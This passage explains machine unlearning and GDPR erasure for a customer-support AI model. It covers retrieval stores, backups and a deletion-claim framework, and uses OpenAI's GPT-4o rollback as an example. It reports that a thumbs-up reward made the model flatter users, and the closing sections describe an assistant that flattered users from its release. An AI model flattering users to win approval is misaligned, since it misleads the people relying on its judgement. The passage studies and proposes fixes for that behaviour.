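OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes appeared to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and the company released the update anyway.

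OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

This repaired the model's behaviour without unlearning. OpenAI had an earlier version that behaved acceptably, so it didn't need a forget set or a list of the ratings responsible. However, the repair made the assistant only as candid as that earlier version. An operator without an acceptable earlier version can copy the first step but not the second.

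### Information outside the model

An assistant's database may include a *retrieval store*, from which the system copies relevant passages into the prompt, and a *memory* of saved facts and conversation summaries for each user. The system also has search indexes, temporary caches, logs and backups.

Retraining the model does not delete these copies. If the former customer's conversations remain in the retrieval store, a question about a similar illness could bring one of them into the prompt, and the new assistant could repeat her story even though it was never trained on it.

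Xu and colleagues therefore recommend tracing the original records, anything derived from them, and anything that could restore them. For the support company, the derived material might include a summary of common complaints, a smaller model trained to imitate the assistant, or a scoring model trained on the same conversations. An engineer who restored a backup after a system failure could bring the records back months later. The next round of fine-tuning could also bring them back if it used an old log.

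In their framework, a deletion claim has to hold for every known route by which the information could return. If V is the amount of the target that a test finds along route p, under access condition a, at time h after the deletion, the requirement is

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p) for every p, a and h in the declared scope

where ε(p) is the most that the operator has agreed to tolerate on that route. The system must also stay useful and keep unrelated information largely unchanged. A missing test leaves the claim unsupported, even if all the completed tests went well.

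This is hard because small chances of failure add up. If there are eight places to clear and each independently has a 95% chance of being clean, the chance that all eight are clean is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Some copies may also be outside the operator's control. Xu and colleagues point out that a supplier's acknowledgement of a deletion request doesn't verify that it deleted anything. The operator can still ask for deletion, and the GDPR generally requires it to tell recipients of the data about an erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

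### The company's two complaints

For complaint (a), the company could argue that its model is anonymous and that Article 17 therefore doesn't reach the parameters. It would have to show that nobody could reasonably extract her address or illness from a model trained on forty of her conversations. Repeating the fine-tuning is likely to take less work than proving that, and it gives her what she asked for. The company should:

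1. Delete her conversations from the archive, the training file, the retrieval store, its summaries and any saved memory, and notify the suppliers that hold copies.
2. Add a temporary filter for her address and the most recognisable details of her illness.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning from the pretrained model without her conversations, and test and release the result.
4. Delete the old assistant and any models derived from it, and make sure that backups and later training runs can't bring her data back.

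The filter holds some of her information, so the company should delete the filter once the new assistant is in use. If the company then finds that the pretrained model can still produce her address, it may need to keep a filter to control that output, though not as proof that it deleted her data.

The company can then tell her that it fine-tuned the current assistant without her forty conversations, and list the other places it deleted them from. It can't promise the same about the pretraining text, which another developer chose. The EDPB expects a company that uses another developer's model to make an appropriate check on whether that developer processed personal data unlawfully, for example by looking for regulatory or court findings.

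Complaint (b) doesn't require deletion. The assistant has flattered users since its release, so the company has no better version to restore. On the first day, it can add an instruction to judge plans candidly and to keep to a correct answer when a user merely objects. It can then train the model on pairs of weak and strong plans, with honest and kind replies to both, and on conversations where the user is sometimes right to object. Afterwards, it can test the assistant on new conversations to measure whether flattery has fallen and check that the assistant hasn't become harsh or stubborn. If the assistant passes, the company can claim to have reduced flattery by the amount it measured.

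The company should retrain without the customer's conversations before it deals with the flattery, relying on the new instruction in the meantime. Repeating the fine-tuning from the pretrained model discards the old parameters, so the effect of any earlier training against flattery would be lost. The company should also check that none of her conversations is among the examples it uses to train or test the assistant for flattery, or repairing the flattery could put their influence back into the model.
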